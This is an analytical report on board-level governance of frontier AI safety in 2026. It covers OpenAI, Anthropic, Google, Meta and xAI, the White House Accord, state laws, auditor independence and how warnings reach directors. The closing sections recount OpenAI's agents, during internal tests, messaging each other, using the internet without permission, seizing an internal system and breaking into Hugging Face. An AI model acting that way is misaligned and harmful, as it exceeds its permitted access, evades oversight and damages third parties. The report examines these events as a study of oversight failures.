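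Outsiders cannot easily tell how closely OpenAI follows the process. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused some of its work on the model, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, as its *Path to Astra* explains. The August announcement describes what "we" concluded and did, but does not mention the advisory group, the chief executive or the committee. OpenAI could add one sentence to such announcements saying who made the decision and when the committee heard about it.

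### OpenAI's Irish board

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with EU and Californian AI law, makes a different group of directors, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for overseeing severe risks "for EU purposes". This framework covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including any single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

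The Irish company is the legal provider of OpenAI's most advanced models in the EU, so it makes sense to give its board the duty. But staff elsewhere train the models, and the Irish directors probably could not do much more than keep a model out of Europe. The directors and the Safety and Security Committee both receive important changes to the framework. The framework does not name the Irish directors or list the test results they receive. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI approves a release, but that document does not mention the Irish board.

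### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

The first step in the process also changed in 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling TNW, a technology news site, that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

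The two accounts differ less than they seem to. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), it is undisputed that OpenAI gave responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the Preparedness team since February, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

There are good arguments for this arrangement. TNW points out that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them, and that specialists who work beside the engineers may notice problems sooner. The drawback is that no single team sees all the risks. A director who wants to know how dangerous a model is overall now depends on Jain or the Safety Advisory Group to combine several specialists' views.

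The more serious worry is that the safety team may not be independent enough. TNW also reported that OpenAI moved its safety work back into its research division in July, when the previous head of safety left. If the people who repeat a safety test work for the same boss as those who first ran it, they have less reason to report a more worrying result. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which suggests having a risk executive who does not also run research. If Jain reports to the head of research, OpenAI needs somebody else as its risk executive or a good argument for a different structure.

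### Anthropic's trust and its Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no nonprofit controls it. In 2023 it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors, rising over time to a majority. The trustees choose their own successors. Christiano was one of the first trustees and left in 2024 to work for the US government.

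OpenAI's committee can halt a release directly, whereas Anthropic's trustees have power only over the directors and would have to persuade or replace them. That could take longer than the release decision. However, directors chosen by the trustees may be more willing to challenge the chief executive, so the trustees might rarely need to step in.

Anthropic's shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. Anthropic described this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, but did not disclose the required majority when it announced the trust. Shareholders could therefore take away the trustees' powers if they blocked a very profitable launch. OpenAI's Foundation is better protected, because under the agreement with the California Attorney General only the Foundation's own board can give up the shares that carry its control.

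Inside Anthropic, the decision to release a model has rested mainly with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. He has the expertise and standing to challenge a model, but his other two positions tie him closely to the people who build it.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 was clearer than OpenAI's about what goes to the board. Staff tested the model and wrote a report on its abilities. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided to release the model, they first had to send the board and the trust their decision, the report and any feedback on it. The release didn't need approval from either body, but both received the evidence in time to object. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with one that relies more on regular risk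 reports, parts of which it publishes.

### Founders' votes at Google, Meta and xAI

The other large developers give their boards little or no formal role in AI safety. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI all scored 10% or less for a board risk committee in SaferAI's study, and none has publicly committed to anything like OpenAI's committee.

At Google, councils of employees review what to do when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has an audit committee of independent directors, and in 2024 some shareholders proposed adding AI to that committee's written duties. The proposal failed. It had little chance without the support of the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold about half the votes because their shares carry ten votes each.

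A board has less power to overrule the chief executive when a founder controls most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and controls about 60% of its votes. Meta's directors could legally order him to delay a model, but he could then replace them. Elon Musk has a similar position at SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, so Delaware's duty of oversight does not apply to its directors.

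Alphabet's position is a little better. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not a founder, so the directors could overrule him if the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, agreed or did not intervene.

Founder control can also help safety. A founder who wants to spend six months on testing can ignore shareholders who want to launch now, while an ordinary chief executive might lose their job for doing the same. But this depends entirely on what the founder wants, and a board exists partly so that a company's safety doesn't depend on one person.

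Microsoft and Nvidia have no controlling shareholder. Nvidia's founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, owns less than 5% of its shares. Microsoft's board has a committee on environmental, social and public policy whose duties include responsible AI, although executives decide whether to release a model. Both boards could realistically overrule their chief executives, so they mainly lack a published rule requiring that they receive safety evidence.

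In the table below, "undisclosed" means that the company's published safety framework does not describe the arrangement. For the last five companies, this is what SaferAI's researchers found in December 2025.

| Developer | Body at board level | Independence | Power to stop a release | Safety evidence it receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation | No chief executive since 2024. Kolter and Christiano are not directors of the company | Yes, even if the model is within OpenAI's risk limits | Briefings from management, technical and monitoring reports, and anything it asks for. Whether it must see the full test reports is undisclosed |
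| Anthropic | The board, with directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees have no financial stake, but a large majority of shareholders can change the trust | The board can. The trust can only replace directors | Under the 2025 policy, the release decision, the report on the model's abilities and any feedback, all before release. Since February 2026, the policy has relied more on regular risk reports |
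| Google | No AI safety committee disclosed | Two founders hold about half the votes | Only the board's general power over management | Undisclosed |
| Meta | No AI safety committee disclosed | The chief executive controls most of the votes | The board's general power, but the chief executive can replace the directors | Undisclosed |
| SpaceX/xAI | No AI safety committee disclosed | The chief executive controls most of the votes | The board's general power, but the chief executive can replace the directors | Undisclosed |
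| Microsoft | Environmental, social and public policy committee | No controlling shareholder | Only the board's general power over management | Undisclosed for individual models |
| Nvidia | No AI safety committee disclosed | No controlling shareholder | Only the board's general power over management | Undisclosed |

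## The case for outside auditors and binding law

Almost everyone who oversees AI inside a company gains when the company does well. Engineers and executives at AI developers often own shares, and even an internal auditor who reports to the board depends on the company for a salary. Delaying a model's release could cost them and hundreds of colleagues money, so even honest staff have a reason to hope that the model passes its tests. Supporters of outside auditors and binding law conclude that accountability inside a company works only if outsiders can check it and the law can punish failures.

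Competition also gives even careful directors a reason to hurry, because a developer that spends three extra months on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks more acute. A law that applies to every developer reduces this pressure in a way that no committee or trust at a single company can.

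### The case for self-policing

Many executives and officials believe that companies know their own systems best and should police themselves. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that it is "very hard" for anyone to examine AI models because they are so complex, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. This view has some merit, because a developer's engineers know what they trained a model on, which tests it may have seen before, and where its safeguards are weakest. An outside auditor could spend weeks learning all this, and the developer might replace the model soon afterwards.

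Legislators find it just as hard to keep up. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had helped make the proposals of an earlier House task force obsolete. Giving outsiders access to an unreleased model also creates a security risk, since a thief could bribe or hack any of them.

Supporters of self-policing also think safety is good business. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House, "Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Companies have sometimes held back without a law requiring it. OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model in September 2026, and Anthropic has delayed training its next one by at least six weeks. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference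 for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The argument from knowledge is a good reason for developers to run most of the tests, but a weaker reason for nobody else to check them. Bank examiners are useful even though a bank knows its loans better than they do. The argument from trust works best for harms that customers can see, such as a chatbot that gives wrong answers. Customers can't see that a developer skipped a test or that its security around an unreleased model is poor. The examples of restraint show only that some companies' leaders sometimes chose to hold back.

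### What six companies signed

The US government now relies mainly on self-policing to address the risks of the most advanced models. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

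The Accord calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

| Layer | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including the risk that it helps with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and to stop it hacking or entering systems in unintended ways |
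| An internal team | To check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | To assess whether the controls are working |
| An independent committee of the board | To receive reports from the people who run the controls, the internal team and the external auditor, and to make sure the company fixes what they find |

This is close to the three lines model, with an outside auditor added. The last layer, the board committee, matters most for directors because it would hear from three groups instead of relying on one executive's summary. It would also be new at most of the companies, as Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had not disclosed a board committee for AI safety. According to *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that the companies' boards would independently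 review the auditors' reports. But the chief executives of Meta and SpaceX each have enough votes to replace those directors.

Several of the measures already existed in some form. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the leading developers already had internal controls, but that OpenAI's had failed to keep the model that attacked Hugging Face off the internet.

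The Accord creates no legal duties, and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding". The text says it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time, but critics doubted that the companies would do enough before then. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

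Investors may have some power to enforce a commitment to independent safety audits. Google, Meta and Nvidia are listed companies, and one that told shareholders it had an independent safety auditor when it had none could face a lawsuit for misleading them. That threat would discourage a company from lying about having an audit, but not from choosing an undemanding one.

### The dates agreed in December

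The September document had no deadlines. On 3 December 2026, the six companies agreed on deadlines with the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines.

| By | Each company will |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety |
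| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance |

The word "aim" applies only to the last row. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed" to the minimum standards but "will aim" to have the committee meet. The companies therefore made firmer promises about hiring and planning than about the board.

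The order of the dates is also awkward. An auditor hired on the last day of December would have one month before the committee meets, and the standards for the controls are due on the day of that meeting, so directors could meet on time with no audit to read. A company without such a committee yet will probably let its executives choose the auditor, because the committee may not exist until a month later.

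There is no deadline for finishing an audit or fully implementing the safeguards. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies must monitor models in "critical areas", which nobody has defined. Faisal also reports that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that several of them founded. This is convenient for both sides, but a regulator would normally want to question each company separately.

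The task force has used stronger language than the Accord, though the Accord gives it no penalties to impose. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the task force began work in October, it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

### What California and New York require

Two US states have passed binding laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

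| | The Accord | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | The six companies that signed | Developers of the most advanced models, with most duties for those whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Largely the same developers |
| What they publish | A roadmap for safety controls | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework, and a report with each new model |
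| Serious incidents | No reporting deadline | Tell the state within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Tell the state within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Yes, with no completion date | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it measures catastrophic risks, what safeguards it uses, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and which internal governance practices ensure staff do this. The developer must follow that framework. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, so the law covers some dangers that arise before a release.

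SB 53 requires developers to follow their published safety frameworks, which makes each framework something close to law for its developer. This could matter a great deal to directors, because Delaware's courts treat knowingly breaking the law much more severely than ignoring company policy. If a framework requires stronger security for a model that is good at hacking, directors who knowingly approve a launch without that security would be approving a violation of SB 53, and shareholders would have a much better case against them.

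SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives them a reason to promise less. A developer can comply by publishing a vague framework and following it. The law lets the company choose its governance practices, so a framework that gives the board no role could still be legal.

California's definition of a serious incident is narrow, too. A model that escapes its developer's control counts if it causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer counts if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into another company's computers during a test but hurts nobody may not count. Directors who hear only about incidents the company must report to the state could miss the kind of event that led to the Accord.

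The fines under California's SB 53 are small for companies of this size. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding, which is 30,000 times the law's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act allows larger fines for developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A public finding that a developer broke its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than California's fine.

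Critics of self-policing also want companies to pay for the harm they cause. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, called for "robust legal liability" in response to the Accord. A court can award damages even if no regulator understood the model beforehand, much as the tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face. The suit alleges that the company broke California's law against unauthorised computer access. But courts act after the harm, and a company can't pay out more than it is worth, so liability is weakest for the largest disasters.

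### Evaluators inside the labs

Neither the Accord nor the state laws require an outsider to be present when a developer decides whether a model is safe. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes that Congress require this. Under the proposal, evaluators would work inside the labs, developers would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, and the government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

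An evaluator who works inside the lab could catch problems sooner than an auditor who visits once a year. Suppose a research team's test puts a model just under the company's danger limit, and the risk team has no time to repeat the test before launch. The auditor would discover this months later, while the evaluator could ask for the repeat that week. The evaluator could also monitor models that the company uses internally and may never release. Working in the lab would also teach the evaluator how the company operates, which partly answers Trump's point about complexity.

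US regulators already station staff inside companies in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors at nuclear power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has examiners inside the largest national banks. The record at banks is mixed. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left information about the trades out of its reports to the OCC, and that the OCC had failed to follow up on reports that showed the bank breaking its own risk limits.

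Evaluators therefore need more than presence. They need a right to see the raw test results, someone outside the company who must act on their warnings, and protection from growing too close to the people they watch. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally moved its resident inspectors to another plant after at most seven years. AI evaluators might need to move sooner, because developers can offer salaries that no government agency could match, and an evaluator who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to be lenient.

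A board would also need to know what the evaluators find. If evaluators report only to the government, directors could learn late that one considers a model dangerous. Congress could prevent this by requiring evaluators to send serious findings to the regulator and an independent board committee at the same time.

### Anthropic's draft bill and "regulatory capture"

Anthropic had already been circulating a confidential AI bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to TNW, safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's draft would not have required evaluators to hold a licence. To block a model, the government would have had to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and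 that it would rewrite it.

The critics had a good case on each point. Without licences, a developer could choose an evaluator with little expertise. The word "imminent" is a problem because the government may have strong evidence that a model is dangerous but be unable to prove when the danger will arise. And if the bill overrode laws like SB 53, it would need to replace their duties with federal ones at least as strong. The best argument for involving a court is that an official who can block models could abuse that power, for example by punishing a company that had criticised the president. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the government block a model for a few weeks and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer.

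David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, opposed the November proposal from the other direction, calling it "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes an industry, or its largest companies, getting regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Here the worry would be that Anthropic wants rules that it can afford and smaller rivals cannot. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $50 million would spend 20%.

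People with very different politics share some of this suspicion. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Karpf supports regulation but doesn't want AI executives to design it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, although Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of Anthropic's main rivals, both welcomed his September essay.

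Whether the charge is fair depends on the details. Congress could exempt smaller developers from most of the cost, as California did by setting a revenue threshold of $500 million. The proposed power to block training would also apply to Anthropic, which has more to lose from it than a company far behind. But the October draft shows why legislators shouldn't simply adopt a company's text. Every part that critics objected to would have made the law less burdensome for Anthropic.

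The charge of capture also applies to self-policing, because letting an industry write its own rules gives it more control than lobbying for a law that Congress can amend. Under the Accord, the companies will meet regularly to agree their own safety standards, and each will hire its own auditor. Sacks nonetheless praised the Accord because the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

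### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors hired this way reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%.

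The researchers changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and their factories went on to cut pollution. Because the researchers made the changes together, it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging an AI model. But the auditors already had the skills to report accurately, and they began to do so when their incentives changed.

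Under the Accord, as is usual, each developer hires its own auditor. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that nobody has said what independence requires, who is qualified, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then audit them. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties, use defined criteria and accept independent review of their work. Although Desai's company sells AI assessments and would gain from rules that favour established firms, Desai is right that these standards are missing.

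The market for auditors makes independence harder. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, and those that can need developers to give them access to future models. An evaluator who publishes a damaging report might not get access to the developer's next model. A regulator could end this dependence by assigning auditors and charging developers a fee to pay them. Without a new law, the board committee could choose the auditor itself and sign a multi-year contract, so that executives can't drop the firm after one critical report.

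### What the auditor can see and what counts as a pass

An outside auditor, like an internal one, needs to see test records and interview staff as well as read policies. The auditor would also have to rerun tests on the model to judge whether they were any good. The December commitments don't specify any level of access. Desai argues that readers can mistake a favourable report from a narrow audit for approval of the whole system, so the report should list what the auditor did not examine.

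Auditors also need standards to audit against. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules, but AI has no equally accepted rules for deciding whether a safeguard is strong enough. Each signatory will have its own minimum standards by 31 January, so one auditor could pass a developer for meeting a low standard while another criticises a rival for narrowly missing a high one.

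Some standards exist for part of an outside auditor's job. In 2025 the startup AIUC released AIUC-1, a framework for AI safety audits, with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives at large US companies. AIUC and the AICPA, the main US accountants' body, now offer it together with SOC 2, a common examination of how well a company protects its customers' data. The combined service includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This could be very useful to a bank or an airline that wants to buy an AI agent. It is much less clear that OpenAI's directors could use it to find out whether an unreleased model might escape from its test environment.

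### The record of financial auditing

Financial auditing is the closest model for what the Accord asks for, but it has sometimes failed badly. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for audit work in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other services. Enron collapsed in 2001, after Andersen had approved its misleading accounts for years. In Germany, EY audited the payments company Wirecard for about a decade before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020.

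After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. The Act requires a committee of independent directors, rather than the chief executive, to hire the auditor and set the fee. It also created a public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to inspect the auditors' work.

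The inspectors still found that in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because the PCAOB deliberately picks many of the riskier ones. A poor audit also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. But financial auditing has a century of experience, detailed rules and heavy penalties behind it. A first audit of a frontier model, by a firm that may never have done one, is unlikely to be more reliable.

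Inspection does seem to improve audits. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign companies listed in the United States, some of which had auditors in countries that refused to allow PCAOB inspections. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to report weaknesses in a company's controls and to warn that the company might not survive. The countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the experiment in Gujarat, where auditors also knew that someone might check their work.

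Nobody will inspect the auditors that the six companies hire by 31 December. Until a law creates an inspector, a board committee could ask a second firm to repeat a sample of the auditor's tests without telling the auditor which ones. If the results differ, the directors will know not to rely on the audit alone.

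## Whether bad news reaches the board

Most warnings start with employees who never meet a director. Defenders of board oversight think ordinary reporting lines carry the serious warnings upwards. A manager who hides a failed safety test could lose their job if caught, and since the McDonald's ruling a Delaware company's executives could also face a lawsuit. Managers have to hold back most of what they hear, because many alerts are false alarms. Critics reply, as Sharpe did, that managers' own biases affect what they hold back, and that those managers would often lose most from a delay.

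Some bad news does reach the board. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about its technology, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Executives told directors and staff that April but did not tell the public or federal law enforcement, as Newser's *OpenAI Kept Mum After Hacker Stole Its Secrets* reports. A break-in is obviously bad news, though, and the dispute is mostly about warnings whose importance a manager has to judge.

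### How four honest managers can lose most warnings

In a hypothetical organisation, an engineer's warning has to get past a team lead, a head of department, the risk team and the executive who writes the board's papers. All four are honest, and each passes on 80% of the serious warnings they receive. Of 100 serious warnings, 80 get past the team lead, 64 past the head of department and 51 past the risk team, and 41 reach the board (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41). The directors miss the other 59, even though everyone in the chain does a fairly good job.

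Suppose the engineer can also write to a board committee in confidence, and that this second route works half the time, whatever happens on the first. About half of the 59 warnings lost on the first route then get through on the second, so about 70 of the 100 arrive. Without the second route, each of the four would have to pass on about 92% of warnings to match that.

Defenders of reporting lines can reply that a serious problem rarely produces only one warning. If four engineers each send one, and each warning independently has a 41% chance of reaching the board, there is an 88% chance that at least one arrives. But if all four warnings go to the same team lead, who thinks the problem is minor, they will probably all stop there.

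The two routes can also fail together. If a quarter of engineers are too afraid to use either one, the share of warnings that reach the board falls from 70% to 53%.

### What OpenAI's directors did not hear in 2022 and 2023

When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. He returned within days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. One of them, Helen Toner, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

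Toner repeated some of this under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. She testified that directors were routinely left uninformed about major developments, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that she was not surprised that she hadn't heard about ChatGPT, because she was used to the board not being well informed.

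Two other witnesses described similar problems. Tasha McCauley, another director who left, testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

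Altman said in 2024 that he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. OpenAI's main reply to the former directors has been a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. The firm concluded in March 2024 that the board had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, and that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report.

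WilmerHale's conclusion explains why the directors acted, but not what they had been told. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive because they keep learning things late. In Musk's case, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. That verdict doesn't settle what the directors had been told either, because the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and the jury did not have to decide how well Altman had informed the board.

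Toner and McCauley have a reason to defend a decision that went badly for them. Still, they testified under oath, and Murati, who briefly became chief executive when the board dismissed Altman, gave a similar account of his honesty. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that directors were poorly informed, but weaker evidence that anyone deliberately misled them about safety.

The failure to tell the board about ChatGPT may also have a fairly innocent explanation. OpenAI released it as a "research preview", using technology similar to models it already offered to other companies, and many staff did not expect it to attract much attention. A manager could have thought it too minor to mention. If so, a written rule that directors be told about every public launch would have solved the problem, while more candid managers would not have.

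### When warnings arrive and little changes

Even before ChatGPT, some OpenAI employees took concerns about weak security to top executives and the board, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the matter. One concern was that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some employees came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

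OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted systems. One of the sources said that in August 2026 a senior executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve security infrastructure.

This counts against the simplest version of the critics' argument, since employees got past their managers and reached the board. It offers the defenders little support, because staff were still complaining years later. The sources are anonymous, and a complaint at one meeting may not give directors enough detail to act on. A committee that logs each warning, names someone to answer it and sets a deadline would at least know which warnings management had left unresolved.

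### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during an internal test, left a much fuller record of warnings. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How far the warning went |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the attack | Two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests | Top executives |
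| Late May | An internal team saw an AI agent exchange messages with other agents, and saw agents use the internet without permission | Not disclosed |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff, who advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and took it offline | The incident response team, but its leaders did not recognise the significance of the agents' messages |
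| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI realised |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to connect OpenAI's models with the attack | Executives, who then received regular reports |
| 24 July | OpenAI said its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing a review | The board committee, by this date at the latest |

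The emails come from Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every report seriously and has internal channels for safety concerns, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation. OpenAI employees also said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security made most of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. If so, a board that relied on Altman for security news would have heard it second-hand.

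OpenAI's own report supports what the two employees said about monitoring. The company had been checking its models' written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, but had concentrated on models that staff used for coding rather than on research tests. It believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. The two employees' warnings were specific and reached people with the power to act on them, although executives receive many warnings and journalists look for the ones that came true.

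The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, but it stopped much lower in the organisation. The on-call staff knew that agents were using an internal system in ways nobody had intended. They did not think this was serious enough to stop the test, so executives probably had nothing to screen.

These failures need different remedies. The two employees were worried and could have used a confidential line to the board committee if they trusted it. The on-call staff would have had no reason to use one, so only an automatic escalation rule could have taken their alert further.

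OpenAI has since introduced a rule of this kind for its new monitoring system. If the staff who receive a severe alert cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

The company is also writing down which events staff must escalate and who may pause or restart work. Its published plan sets no deadline for telling the Safety and Security Committee, whereas Boeing adopted a goal of telling directors about serious incidents within 24 hours.

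OpenAI has not said publicly when the committee first heard about the incident. The earliest public sign of its involvement is a company statement of 24 July, in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). If the committee first heard on 20 July, it learned of the attack promptly but may have heard nothing about the alerts of the previous two months. Directors who had known about the June alert could have asked why the tests were resuming on 7 July.

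### Nobody independent has examined who knew what

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report showed that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI was less direct, writing that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. The report focuses on technical lessons, and OpenAI is separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave during training and tests.

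OpenAI also invited two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand full records of what individual agents had done and reasoned, which is unusually generous access to a company's internal data.

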